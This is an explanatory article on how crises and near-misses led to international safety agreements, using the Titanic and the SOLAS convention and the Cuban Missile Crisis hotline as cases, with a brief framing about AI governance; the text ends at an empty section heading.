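# Crises and near-misses as triggers of international safety agreements

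## How a shock can lead to an international agreement

International safety agreements are commitments between governments to prevent accidents or attacks, or to limit the damage from them. Most concern fields where a failure in one country can harm people in another, such as shipping, nuclear power and weapons. Several of the best known followed a shock, meaning a sudden disaster or near-miss that draws governments' attention to a danger. Governments wrote the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) after the *Titanic* sank in 1912. In 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and, together with Britain, signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. Two conventions on nuclear accidents followed the explosion at the Chernobyl power station in 1986. Other shocks have had much less effect on international law.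 For example, no new treaty followed the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011.

People who want international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what to expect from this history. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that rapid progress may become possible only when governments and companies can no longer ignore the consequences of inaction, and that an AI crisis could bring this about. It does not call a crisis desirable, and most of its advice is about preparing for one. Others who favour agreements think it unwise to count on a "warning shot", an event that makes an extreme risk believable without being a global catastrophe, because it might come too late or governments might respond by racing harder to develop AI.

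### How states make an agreement

A treaty usually begins as a proposal from a government or an international organisation. Officials or experts write a draft, and delegates negotiate its wording and then adopt the text. Adoption is the formal act that establishes a treaty's form and content, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*. Generally, every state taking part must consent to the text, but an international conference can adopt one by a two-thirds vote of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. An outvoted state loses little, because adoption does not oblige it to join.

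States then sign the treaty. Many treaties also require ratification, the later act by which a state accepts the treaty as binding, often after a vote in its parliament. In those cases, signing shows that a state is willing to continue the process, but it can still decide not to join. According to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the official custodian of several nuclear treaties, a signatory must still refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The last stage is entry into force, which South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, defines as the moment when a treaty becomes legally binding. The treaty sets the condition for this, commonly a certain number of ratifications.

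The rules for adopting, signing and bringing a treaty into force come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which went through the same stages. The UN General Assembly called for a conference in resolutions of December 1966 and December 1967. Delegates met in Vienna for two months in 1968 and about six weeks in 1969, adopted the convention on 22 May 1969 and opened it for signature the next day. It entered into force on 27 January 1980, more than ten years later. No disaster prompted this convention, but the gap between signature and entry into force matters for any claim that a shock "produced" a treaty, because a government can sign while the public is still frightened and then face the harder vote on ratification after the fear has passed.

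A political declaration avoids that wait because it creates no legal obligation. The United Nations convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its name, and the United Nations guide adds that the parties must have intended to create legal rights and duties. Britain and China's 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong is therefore a treaty despite its name. The Rio Declaration of 1992 is a statement of aspirations, and states often choose the word "declaration" to signal this. A government that ignores such a statement may face political consequences, but it does not break a treaty.

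Some binding forms are faster than a full convention. In an exchange of notes, two governments send each other documents with the same content, sometimes to avoid needing legislative approval. A protocol adds specific obligations to an existing general convention, as the 1987 Montreal Protocol did to the 1985 framework convention on the ozone layer. The choice of form therefore affects how much governments can finish before their attention moves elsewhere.

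### Problems, proposals and politics

The American political scientist John Kingdon developed one of the most widely used theories of why a proposal succeeds at one moment and fails at another. His 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* dealt with the US federal government. Kingdon started from the 1972 "garbage can" model of organisations. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), this model holds that problems, solutions, participants and occasions for a decision often exist independently and combine in unpredictable ways.

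Kingdon grouped these elements into three streams. The problem stream contains conditions that officials might treat as problems, though they take only a fraction of them seriously. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals. The politics stream covers the national mood, pressure from interest groups and parties, and changes of government. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress in *Multiple streams analysis* that attention can shift to a new issue very quickly, while a serious proposal takes far longer because specialists keep revising it until it looks workable, affordable and acceptable to colleagues, the public and elected officials. Solutions may therefore have to exist before anyone in power looks for them.

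A policy window is the short period in which the streams can meet: officials are paying attention to a problem, a workable proposal is available, and the people in charge have both a motive and an opportunity to adopt it. Most windows close before anyone uses them. Someone usually has to connect the streams, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, describes them as individuals who invest considerable time, energy and resources in changing the agenda. They persuade officials that a proposal the entrepreneurs already favour would solve the current problem.

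In this theory a shock acts mainly on the problem stream, and its effect there may be brief. Kingdon thought that on a crowded agenda an event holds attention only if it reinforces a problem "already in the back of people's minds". Drawing on the same body of work, Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention to a problem may rise and last only when policymakers know that a solution exists. On this view, if specialists have drafted nothing before a disaster, it is likely to lead to an inquiry and speeches but no agreement.

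There is a lot of evidence for the theory, but it is rather soft. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg, in *Alive and Kicking at 40*, count 645 English-language journal articles from 2000 to 2022 that applied it, the great majority of them case studies. DeLeo and colleagues acknowledge the complaint that researchers have used the same vocabulary with different definitions. Applying the theory backwards from a successful treaty is particularly risky, because almost every treaty has some earlier draft or proposal that a historian can present as the ready solution. Shocks that led to no agreement provide a check on this, if ready proposals turn out to have been missing or the politics was plainly against them.

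### Birkland's focusing events

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for disasters and crises, but also for powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences. The political scientist Thomas Birkland later argued that this was too broad (Birkland (2018) restates the objection) and gave the term a narrower meaning that researchers could test. His *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, defines a focusing event as sudden and relatively rare. The event does harm, or reveals the possibility of greater future harm, and the harm falls on a particular place or community. The public and policymakers learn of the event at about the same time.

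Whether everyone learns of a danger at the same time affects who has power. If officials or an industry learn of it first, they can prepare their own account. When everyone learns at once, groups that have long wanted change can use the event before their opponents have settled on a reply.

Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, compared natural disasters with industrial accidents and found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. They could also lead interest groups to mobilise, some to expand an issue and others to contain it. The outcome varied with the type of event and the mix of specialists and interest groups around it. These findings are about what people discuss and don't show whether any law will change.

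### What changes between states

Kingdon and Birkland studied domestic politics, chiefly in the United States, where the legislature can pass a law over a minority's objections and the courts can enforce it. States have no such legislature above them. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg point out that Kingdon never discussed whether his model could work internationally, although later researchers have applied it to the European Union and the United Nations.

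The greatest difference is that each state decides for itself whether to join a treaty, even when a conference vote has fixed its wording. Political conditions therefore have to be favourable in many capitals within the same few months, and there may be no common public mood to help. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg note that it is unclear whether a European mood exists even within the EU, and they expect autocracies to respond to problems more selectively than democracies do, unless the ruler's survival is at stake. Much also depends on where the damage falls. Damage that crosses borders, known as transboundary harm, gives several governments a stake at once. If the effects of an accident stay inside one country, other governments can treat it as that country's business.

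Domestic leaders who lack votes can build a majority through concessions and package deals. But in a treaty on a dangerous technology, a majority of states is of little use if the leading state in that technology doesn't join. Negotiators have to satisfy the particular governments whose conduct matters, and those governments are often rivals.

Rivalry also makes agreement harder. Two states may both be safer if both accept a limit, but each would gain if only the other kept to it. Each therefore wants to check that the other is complying, and checking can expose secrets. Wilkinson and colleagues described this problem for AI in March 2026. In their account, China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained AI model. They also say the United States has no incentive to restrain its companies by treaty when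 it could regulate them at home. A shock does not automatically remove these obstacles, and one state may see another's accident as a chance to get ahead.

Wilkinson and colleagues expect a severe enough crisis to change leaders' estimates of costs and benefits and to create enough urgency to overcome vetoes. One source they cite for this is Birkland's 1998 article, which is about domestic agendas. Within a state, a crisis can concentrate authority in a president or regulator, who then bypasses the usual objections. No one has that authority over both the United States and Russia, or over both the United States and China, so the claim about vetoes needs support from international cases.

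Agreement is in some respects easier to reach internationally than domestically. Two governments can conclude a bilateral text without waiting for anyone else, and leaders tend to have more discretion in foreign policy. Cairney and Zahariadis note that a US president can raise an issue but often struggles to produce a solution or get it through Congress, though foreign policy may be an exception.

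### Four things a shock might do

Treaties that follow shocks can owe them quite different things. A shock might:

- reveal a new danger, one that governments did not know about or had thought impossible;
- make a known danger felt, so that a risk long familiar to specialists becomes real to leaders and the public;
- change leaders' interests, so that a government which used to gain from refusing an agreement now gains from having one;
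- speed up talks already under way, on a text that states might have finished later without it.

Several of these can happen together, but they leave different evidence. If a shock revealed a danger, files from before it should contain little or nothing about that danger. If the shock made governments take a known danger seriously, there should be earlier warnings, and governments should have changed their minds without much new technical information. Wilkinson and colleagues read both Chernobyl and the 2008 financial crisis this way, as failures that made it possible to govern risks experts had long understood. If the shock changed a government's interests, that government should have accepted terms it had earlier refused and cited new costs as the reason. If talks were already under way, there will be drafts from before the shock.

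Speeding up talks is the hardest effect to measure, because it depends on a guess about when they would have ended without the shock. It is also easy to mistake for one of the other effects. A treaty signed a few months after an accident seems to have been caused by the accident, even if diplomats had settled most of the articles the year before.

How easily a similar agreement could be reached again depends on which of the four effects the shock had. If it only sped up an existing negotiation, the agreement came mostly from that negotiation, and governments can start one at any time. If it made a known danger feel real, a vivid demonstration or a smaller accident might have had the same effect. A treaty that depended on a change in leaders' interests is harder to repeat, because a later shock in another field may leave the main powers' interests unchanged or push them further apart.

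### Disasters and near-misses

A disaster causes damage, while a near-miss could have led to a disaster but did not, as when an officer recognises a false warning of a missile attack in time. Both can be shocks, and Birkland's definition covers both because it includes events that only reveal the possibility of greater harm.

A disaster leaves victims and leads to an inquiry, often with a government under pressure to explain itself, whereas the meaning of a near-miss is open to dispute. One official can argue that only luck prevented a catastrophe, and another can argue from the same facts that the safeguards worked as designed. Near-misses also tend to happen inside one organisation, frequently a military one, which has reasons to keep them secret. A secret near-miss does not meet Birkland's condition that the public and policymakers learn of the event at the same time, so it cannot set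 off the public pressure his theory describes.

A near-miss that is kept secret can still affect the few people who know about it. In arms control, those people may include the leaders who make the decisions, and a head of government who has come close to nuclear war may want a safer arrangement with the other side without any public pressure. The Cuban Missile Crisis frightened leaders and the public at the same time. Some of the Cold War's false alarms became public only years later, when any agreement they might have prompted had either come about in another way or been forgotten.

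## The Titanic and the SOLAS convention

The British liner *Titanic* struck an iceberg in the North Atlantic late on 14 April 1912, during her first voyage, and sank two hours and forty minutes later. About 1,500 people died. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry put the number aboard at 2,201 in *Board of Trade's Administration*. The US Coast Guard's magazine *Proceedings* (2012) gives 2,224, of whom 710 survived. The lifeboats had places for 1,178 people, one in three of the 3,547 the ship could lawfully carry.

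### What failed in April 1912

The *Titanic* carried more lifeboats than British law required. In 1894 the Board of Trade, the ministry that regulated shipping, had issued a table that set the minimum lifeboat provision by a ship's tonnage, regardless of how many people were on board. The highest category, "10,000 and upwards", required 16 boats with a total capacity of 5,500 cubic feet. The largest emigrant steamer afloat when officials drew up the table measured 12,952 tons, while the *Titanic* measured 46,328. A further rule for emigrant ships added three-quarters to the required capacity, in boats or rafts. This brought the *Titanic*'s legal minimum to 9,625 cubic feet, or room for 962 people at 10 cubic feet each.

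The weakness in the lifeboat rules had been known since at least 1886, when a committee of Board of Trade officers pointed out that a ship with 1,200 people aboard had to carry boats for only 216. The committee called for enough life-saving gear for everyone aboard. A year later, a House of Commons committee made a similar recommendation, but only for moderate weather.

Sir Alfred Chalmers, the Board's nautical adviser from 1896 to 1911, told the inquiry he had left the table alone because transatlantic travel had an excellent safety record, ships were getting stronger, and wireless and agreed shipping routes had reduced the danger. He thought 16 boats were the most that a crew could launch quickly, and that more boats would require extra crew with no other work on the voyage. He also said that owners were already voluntarily exceeding the minimum. Lord Mersey, the judge who led the inquiry,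 saw "much force" in these reasons but did not think they justified the delay.

By 1911 the Board had begun a revision. After questions in Parliament, four of its officials drafted scales that required more lifeboats. The most demanding would have given the *Titanic* boats for everyone aboard on the night she sank, but the official who drafted it also proposed a reduction for ships with good watertight compartments, which would have cut the figure to 1,750 people. The Board then consulted an advisory committee, which reported in July 1911. In a May 1912 debate recorded in Hansard (1912), one speaker said the committee had proposed raising the requirement for the largest ships from about 9,600 to 14,300 cubic feet, and that nothing had happened since. At 10 cubic feet a person, that would have been enough for about 1,430 people. Even if the Board had completed this reform before the disaster,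 hundreds of those aboard would still have had no place in a boat.

More boats might not have saved everyone either. About 470 places in the ship's lifeboats went unused. Captain Smith had cancelled a lifeboat drill that day, according to *Proceedings*, and the crew did not launch the first boat until about an hour after the collision. They were still struggling with the last two when the ship went down. The United States Senate Inquiry found, in *Abandoning Ship*, that there was no system for loading the boats and no instructions on how many people each should carry. This evidence partly supports Chalmers's doubt about how many boats a crew could launch, but it also shows how badly a crew could do without drills.

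The other failure was in radio. The steamer *Californian* had stopped for the night in the ice nearby. Her only wireless operator went off duty before the *Titanic* called for help, and although her officers saw rockets, they did not wake him until morning. Lord Mersey concluded that the *Californian* could have come to the rescue and might have saved many, if not all, of those who died. Greg Daugherty, writing for the History channel's website, notes that more recent investigations, which used the position of the wreck found in 1985, put the *Californian* too far away to save many people. The dispute over distance matters more for the captain's reputation than for the rules, because a ship with one operator could receive no distress calls while he slept.

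### What the inquiries recommended

The US Senate acted first, opening committee hearings on 19 April 1912, the day after the survivors reached New York. The United States Senate Inquiry's *"Titanic" Disaster* records 18 days of hearings and 86 witnesses. The British court began to sit on 2 May and examined 97 witnesses over 37 public sittings, according to the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Annex to the Report* (1912).

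The two investigations agreed on the main points. The United States Senate Inquiry's *Recommendations*, of May 1912, called for lifeboat places for every passenger and crew member, two drills a month, and a radio operator on duty day and night with backup power. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Recommendations*, published on 30 July, called for boats for all on board (with exceptions where the Board of Trade thought this impracticable), weekly drills and a continuous radio service. The British inquiry also recommended that ships slow down or change course at night when there was ice near their route.

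The senators wanted much more from shipbuilders. They asked for an inner watertight skin along at least two-thirds of a ship's length, rising above the waterline. They also wanted bulkheads, the walls that divide a hull into compartments, spaced so that any two neighbouring compartments could flood without sinking the ship. Mersey left such questions to a bulkhead committee that the British government had recently appointed.

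Each inquiry also pushed towards an international agreement. Mersey's last recommendation was for a conference on hull subdivision, life-saving equipment, wireless, speed near ice and searchlights, "unless already done". The United States accepted inspection certificates from countries whose laws were close enough to its own, and the Senate committee proposed to end this arrangement unless those countries soon revised their laws. If it ended, foreign ships would have had to meet every American rule before carrying passengers from American ports. European governments whose liners depended on New York would have found a common standard easier to accept than rules written in Washington, so the threat gave them a reason to negotiate apart from grief or public anger.

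### What already existed

In 1912 there was no international maritime safety organisation and there were few international safety standards, Coast Guard officials wrote in their introduction to the 2012 issue of *Proceedings*. That is broadly right, but governments had some practice at agreeing on safety at sea. In 1889 the United States had brought more than two dozen maritime states to a conference in Washington, where they revised the rules for preventing collisions between ships. Most of the main shipping nations then put those rules into their own law. The delegates also discussed a permanent international maritime commission but did not create one.

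Radio regulation had advanced furthest. Governments had agreed on a first radiotelegraph convention in Berlin in 1906, and a 1910 US law required ocean-going passenger steamers with 50 or more people aboard to carry radio. Before the *Titanic* sailed, governments had arranged to meet in London in the summer of 1912 to update the Berlin convention. Thirty-seven delegations attended, and the sinking strongly influenced their discussions. On 5 July 1912, before the British inquiry into the sinking had reported, they signed a convention that addressed part of the *Titanic*'s radio problem. It required a continuous radio watch on certain ships and fixed listening periods on others, and took effect a year later.

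Each state had its own lifeboat rules, and no conference was already scheduled to harmonise them, as there was for radio. An article on DVIDS, the US military's media service, claims that cooperation on the scale of the 1914 convention probably could not have happened in that era without the disaster. The claim is plausible for lifeboats, hulls and ice, since governments had made no comparable preparations for them, but it is too strong for radio.

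### The London conference, 1913–1914

The British government hosted the conference. Marine Review (1915), an American trade magazine, printed an address to the country's society of naval architects in which the speaker said the United States had called for it. According to *Safety at Sea* in the Otago Witness (1913), delegates met at the Foreign Office on 12 November 1913, where the president of the Board of Trade welcomed them. Britain's National Archives gives 23 November as the opening date. Thirteen states took part: Austria-Hungary, Belgium, Britain, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Russia, Spain, Sweden and the United States. Australia, Canada and New Zealand also sent representatives. Lord Mersey presided.

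The National Archives, in *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)*, describes six committees, covering subjects from radio and ship design to ice patrols. On 20 January 1914 the delegates signed a convention of eight chapters. The Spectator (1914) marvelled that governments had reached "almost unanimous" agreement in two months on so technical a subject. It helped that the delegates had the findings of two inquiries and a radio convention already in force, and that the subject did not affect any government's military power.

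The convention applied mainly to powered merchant ships carrying more than 12 passengers between countries, according to the summary in Marine Review's *Safety at Sea* (1914). States could exempt certain voyages that stayed within 200 sea miles of a coast.

The SOLAS convention settled the question of lifeboat capacity, which the Board of Trade had left open since 1886. At any point in a voyage, a ship could carry no more people than it had places for in its lifeboats and approved rafts (Marine Review, 1914). Ships also had to assign emergency duties to crew members and hold musters and drills.

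Ships with 50 or more people aboard had to carry radio, the same threshold Congress had used in 1910. The larger classes of ship also had to keep a continuous radio watch.

The most technical rules covered subdivision. They were based on floodable length, the longest stretch of a ship, centred on a given point, that could fill with water before the ship sank to a line 3 inches below the deck where the bulkheads ended. To calculate it, designers assumed that water could occupy 60 per cent of a cargo hold, 80 per cent of a steamship's machinery space and 95 per cent of passenger areas. The result limited the distance between bulkheads, most strictly on the longest passenger ships. This addressed the way the *Titanic* had sunk, when the water filling her forward compartments pulled the bow down and then spilled over the top of one bulkhead after another.

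The delegates required less hull protection than the American senators had wanted. Ships over 699 feet long had to continue their double bottom up the sides, but only to a height of one-tenth of the ship's breadth. On the *Titanic*, which was 92 feet wide, that would have been about 9 feet above the keel. The British inquiry placed the iceberg's damage at about 10 feet. The inner skin the senators wanted would have reached about 38 feet.

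The convention also set up an international service to watch for ice, warn ships and destroy derelict vessels. An early form of this service already existed. The U.S. Coast Guard's *International Ice Patrol History* records that two U.S. Navy cruisers patrolled the Grand Banks, off Newfoundland, for the rest of 1912. The navy could not spare ships in 1913, so the Revenue Cutter Service, the Coast Guard's predecessor, sent two of its own. According to a U.S. Department of Defense chronology, the other governments invited the United States to run the service because of this experience. The 13 nations interested in transatlantic navigation were to share the cost.

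### War and ratification

The convention was due to take effect on 1 July 1915. The British Parliament passed a law to implement it on 10 August 1914, six days after Britain entered the First World War. Britain ratified the convention on 30 December, but the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, attached a note reserving the right to delay enforcing some of its provisions until the fighting ended. The Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden ratified it at about the same time. No other foreign signatory ratified it, according to the National Archives.

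The treaty list kept by the UK Parliament, *Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (1914), gives 1 July 1915 as the date the 1914 convention entered into force, although histories of SOLAS usually say it never did. The list also has Romania ratifying it in 1905, so its dates deserve some caution. The difference was small in practice, because Britain did not apply its own act implementing the convention. Hansard (1915) records a minister telling the Commons in June 1915 that the government had postponed the act until January 1916. The government kept postponing it long after the war. In November 1928, The London Gazette (1928) published another order, which moved the date to 1 January 1930.

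The United States signed the convention but did not ratify it. President Wilson sent the text to the Senate on 17 March 1914, according to *International Conference on Safety of Life at Sea*, a note written during the First World War. A speaker quoted in *Marine Review* regretted that senators had not approved it at once. The war cannot fully explain the delay, because the United States stayed neutral until 1917.

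Much of the convention's content took effect without the treaty. The ice patrol continued under American management, the 1912 radio convention had been in force since July 1913, and governments copied many of the SOLAS provisions into national rules. Shipping companies had acted before any of them. J. Bruce Ismay, president of the company that controlled the *Titanic*'s owner, told the senators in 1912 that none of its ships would leave port with more people than the lifeboats could hold. Passengers were paying attention, and some lines advertised their new lifeboats. The disaster therefore improved safety on the large liners fairly quickly, but the binding international standard took much longer.

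### The Eastland and the danger of hasty rules

The *Eastland* disaster became the standard warning against writing safety rules too soon after a crisis. On 24 July 1915 the passenger steamer rolled over beside its dock in the Chicago River with about 2,500 people aboard for a company excursion, and 844 died. Three weeks earlier its owners had added three lifeboats and six rafts weighing roughly 15 tons, most of it high on the ship.

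In *Eastland: Legacy of the Titanic* (1995), the economic historian George Hilton argues that added lifeboats caused the Eastland, which was already barely stable, to capsize. Public pressure after the Titanic sank in 1912 had helped bring about the US Seamen's Act of March 1915, which raised lifeboat requirements. A Great Lakes shipping manager had warned Congress that some lake steamers were too shallow and top-heavy to carry the extra weight.

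Other causes contributed, however. The *Eastland* had nearly capsized while crowded in 1904, long before the boats were added. She relied on ballast tanks that the crew filled and emptied by hand, and a federal appeals court in 1935 blamed the engineer's handling of them. The passengers weighed about 175 tons, more than ten times as much as the new equipment, and many were on the upper decks. The boats could still have made the difference on a ship with so little stability, but they cannot have been the only reason she was so unstable.

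"Hasty" is also a poor description of the Seamen's Act, which Congress passed almost three years after the *Titanic* sank. The act's lifeboat rules did not yet bind American ships when the *Eastland* capsized. Her owners had installed the equipment early, which also allowed them to carry more passengers. The 1914 convention had little to do with this, since it covered international voyages and had not taken effect.

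Hilton identifies a real weakness in a rule that counts lifeboat places, because it does not account for the way added boats raise an old ship's centre of gravity. Nobody tested the *Eastland*'s stability after the new equipment went on. Mersey had recognised part of the problem in 1912, when he wrote that providing boats for everyone might require changes to their size, type and stowage. Requiring a stability test for each altered ship would have dealt with the danger while keeping lifeboats for all.

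### From 1929 to tacit acceptance

Governments returned to London in 1929, and 18 nations reached agreement after six weeks in five committees, according to a contemporary report in the archive Maritime History of the Great Lakes. Sir Norman Hill chaired the committee on life-saving appliances. He had also chaired the British advisory committee whose modest 1911 proposal would have left hundreds of people on the *Titanic* without a place in a lifeboat. The 1929 convention replaced the 1914 text, and governments later negotiated three more versions.

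| Version | Adopted or signed | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| 1914 | 20 January 1914 | Planned for 1 July 1915; not applied as planned |
| 1929 | 31 May 1929 | 1 January 1933 |
| 1948 | 10 June 1948 | 19 November 1952 |
| 1960 | 17 June 1960 | 26 May 1965 |
| 1974 | 1 November 1974 | 25 May 1980 |

The dates for the 1960 and 1974 versions of the convention come from the World Meteorological Organization's page *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1960 and 1974*. The 1960 version was the first major task of the UN agency now called the International Maritime Organization (IMO).

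After 1960, governments intended to keep the convention current through regular amendments, but the procedure was too slow. An amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the member states had formally accepted it. Few governments opposed the changes, but accepting them took paperwork and sometimes legislation, and a state that did nothing in effect counted against them. Governments adopted several sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none gathered enough acceptances to enter into force. As shipping spread to more countries, the number of acceptances needed also rose.

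The 1974 convention made silence count as acceptance of an amendment. Under this procedure, called tacit acceptance, an amendment enters into force on a specified date unless an agreed number of parties object before then, according to IMO's *International Conference on Safety of Life at Sea, 1974*. For most of the technical rules, an amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objecting parties together own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Parties normally have two years to object, but governments can shorten this to one. A state that objects does not have to follow the amendment. Changes to the convention's main articles still need explicit acceptance, so states did not grant a general power to bind them.

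This made it much easier to turn a later disaster into binding rules. The British ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Belgium in March 1987, killing 193 people. IMO adopted the first resulting amendments in April 1988, and they took effect in October 1989. The National Archives cites the loss of the cruise ship *Costa Concordia* in 2012 as a more recent disaster that led to amendments. In both cases governments already had a treaty, a technical committee and an amendment procedure, and did not have to persuade each state to join a new treaty.

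## The Cuban Missile Crisis, the hotline and the 1963 test ban

The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 began when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy sent the navy to stop ships from bringing more weapons to the island. For several days the two governments were close to a war that neither wanted. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. By the end of August 1963 the two countries had opened a direct communications link, the "hotline", and signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

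### Slow messages in October 1962

In a letter of 26 October, Khrushchev proposed a way out of the crisis. Soviet ships would carry no more weapons to Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. He compared the two leaders to men pulling on a knotted rope, writing that "the more the two of us pull, the tighter that knot will be tied" (Khrushchev 1962, *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*).

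A messenger took Khrushchev's letter to the US Embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. (9:43 a.m. in Washington). Embassy staff translated it and cabled it to Washington. According to the telegram's heading in *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), the text went on to the White House at 9:15 that evening, about eleven and a half hours after the embassy received the letter. Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone in the White House* puts the longest delays of the crisis at 12 hours.

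Before Kennedy had answered Khrushchev's first letter, a second arrived with an added demand that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Miller's history *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020) describes Kennedy and his advisers basing decisions on guesses about what Moscow intended.

Both leaders turned to faster methods. On 27 October Kennedy gave his reply to the Soviet Embassy and the press. Khrushchev broadcast his acceptance the next day through the Soviet news agency TASS, and Kennedy answered before he had the official text. The White House released that answer at 4:35 p.m., 28 minutes before the time on the telegram that carried it to Moscow.

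Secret offers could not be broadcast. Kennedy was willing to remove the missiles from Turkey, but he did not want his allies to see him giving in to a threat, so he sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to tell the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in person. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, says Robert Kennedy made the offer on condition that it stayed secret. According to *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry*, he also warned that the situation might get out of control "with irreversible consequences".

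On 27 October 1962, an American aircraft was collecting air samples near the North Pole to study Soviet nuclear tests when its pilot made a navigational error and flew over Soviet territory. Khrushchev complained, and Kennedy (1962) explained the mistake on 28 October in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*. If Soviet commanders had taken the plane for the start of an attack, his explanation would have come too late.

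### Proposals for a direct link

The idea of a direct line was several years old by then. Miller dates the first, unsuccessful proposal to 1958 at the latest. Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who studied nuclear strategy, was an early advocate. He thought that leaders would need to talk during a war as well as before one, because they could limit or stop the fighting only if each side understood what the other was offering. He pointed out that the facilities for such talks "may not exist unless somebody has thought to provide them".

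Jess Gorkin, the editor of the American Sunday newspaper magazine *Parade*, took the idea to the public. In March 1960 he published an open letter to Khrushchev and President Dwight Eisenhower headed "Re: Accidental War", according to This Day in Quotes, a website on the origins of phrases. He then pressed the idea on both candidates in that year's presidential election, according to 27east's *High-Stakes Hotline*.

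Before the crisis, governments were already discussing ways to prevent war by surprise attack or miscommunication. The Soviet Union had proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954, and experts from both sides discussed the subject in Geneva in 1958 without result. In September 1961 Kennedy presented a disarmament programme to the United Nations that included a commission to study "failure of communication" as a cause of war. In April 1962 the United States proposed "rapid and reliable communications" among heads of government in a draft treaty it submitted to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, a negotiating body in Geneva. On 16 July the Soviet Union added a similar provision to its own draft.

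Both powers had endorsed better communication three months before the crisis, but each had included it in a plan for "general and complete disarmament", which had little chance of success, and Soviet negotiators would not separate it from the rest.

The crisis made a separate agreement on a hotline possible. On 12 December 1962 the United States gave the Geneva committee a working paper on the risk of war through accident, miscalculation or failure of communication. The Americans suggested several measures that governments could adopt one at a time. On 5 April 1963 the Soviet Union accepted the hotline. In Miller's account, an old proposal had suddenly become attractive and feasible because both leaderships had just faced the prospect of nuclear war.

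### What the two governments built

American and Soviet representatives signed the hotline memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963, and it took effect the same day without waiting for a parliamentary vote. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward". The text, reproduced in Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2021), has three short paragraphs and a technical annex. It required each government to keep the link working on its own territory and to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader.

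The hotline carried text, although films and television have made it famous as a red telephone. Each end had teleprinters, machines that typed out messages sent by wire. The main cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. Operators used a radio circuit through Tangier, Morocco, to coordinate their work and as a backup if the cable failed.

Moscow sent its messages in Russian and Washington in English, so the Soviet Union supplied four sets of Russian-language equipment for the American terminal and received four English-language sets in exchange. Translation still took time, but it now happened in the receiving capital, where officials could read the original and check doubtful words. Written messages also gave leaders an exact record and a little time to think before replying.

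Encrypting the hotline posed a problem of trust between rivals. The United States sold the Soviet Union four sets of encoding equipment. Each government prepared the tapes that held the keys for the messages it sent, and handed them over at the other side's embassy in its own capital. Moscow paid for the cable to Helsinki, Washington paid for the cable to London, and they split the cost of the stretch between Helsinki and London.

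According to a press account from the time, reproduced on the blog Dead Presidents Daily (2007), operators in Washington typed the president's message onto punched tape, checked the typed copy against the original and fed the tape into a transmitter. A device scrambled the text so that nobody at the relay stations could read it. Military staff ran the main American terminal, in the Pentagon, and civilians ran the Soviet one, according to Electrospaces (2012), a website on communications and intelligence. The link opened on 30 August 1963, but neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev ever used it in a crisis.

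### The hotline in use

The first crisis message on the hotline came from Moscow early on 5 June 1967, at the start of the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The superpowers backed opposite sides. They exchanged twenty messages during the efforts to arrange a ceasefire, and President Lyndon Johnson assured the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the United States also wanted the fighting to stop. The Americans explained the movements of their Mediterranean fleet so that Moscow would not mistake them for preparations to join the war.

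On 10 June Kosygin used the hotline to threaten Johnson, writing that the superpowers might clash, with catastrophic results, unless Israel stopped its operations in Syria within hours. Johnson decided he had to look firm and ordered the fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The danger passed partly because Israel had by then captured the territory it wanted. Miller concludes that the hotline intensified the crisis at one critical moment, and points out that neither side had used it in the tense weeks before the war.

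Later leaders also used the hotline to apply pressure. During the India-Pakistan war of 1971, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, helped draft a message meant to "keep up the pressure" on Moscow. Jimmy Carter said he sent his toughest message as president over the hotline after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. A fast channel can prevent a misunderstanding, but it does little when a government understands its rival and wants to frighten it.

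The two governments nevertheless kept improving the hotline. *Hot Line Agreements*, a summary from the Federation of American Scientists, lists a 1971 agreement that added satellite circuits, in operation from 1978, and a 1984 agreement that added fax machines, in use from 1986. Email followed in 2008. In 2013 the Associated Press reported that the link could also carry telephone calls and would soon have video. A Harvard group had warned in 1983 that the hotline might not survive even a fairly small nuclear exchange, so it might have failed in the kind of war that Schelling had hoped it would help to end.

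### Fallout and the first test ban talks

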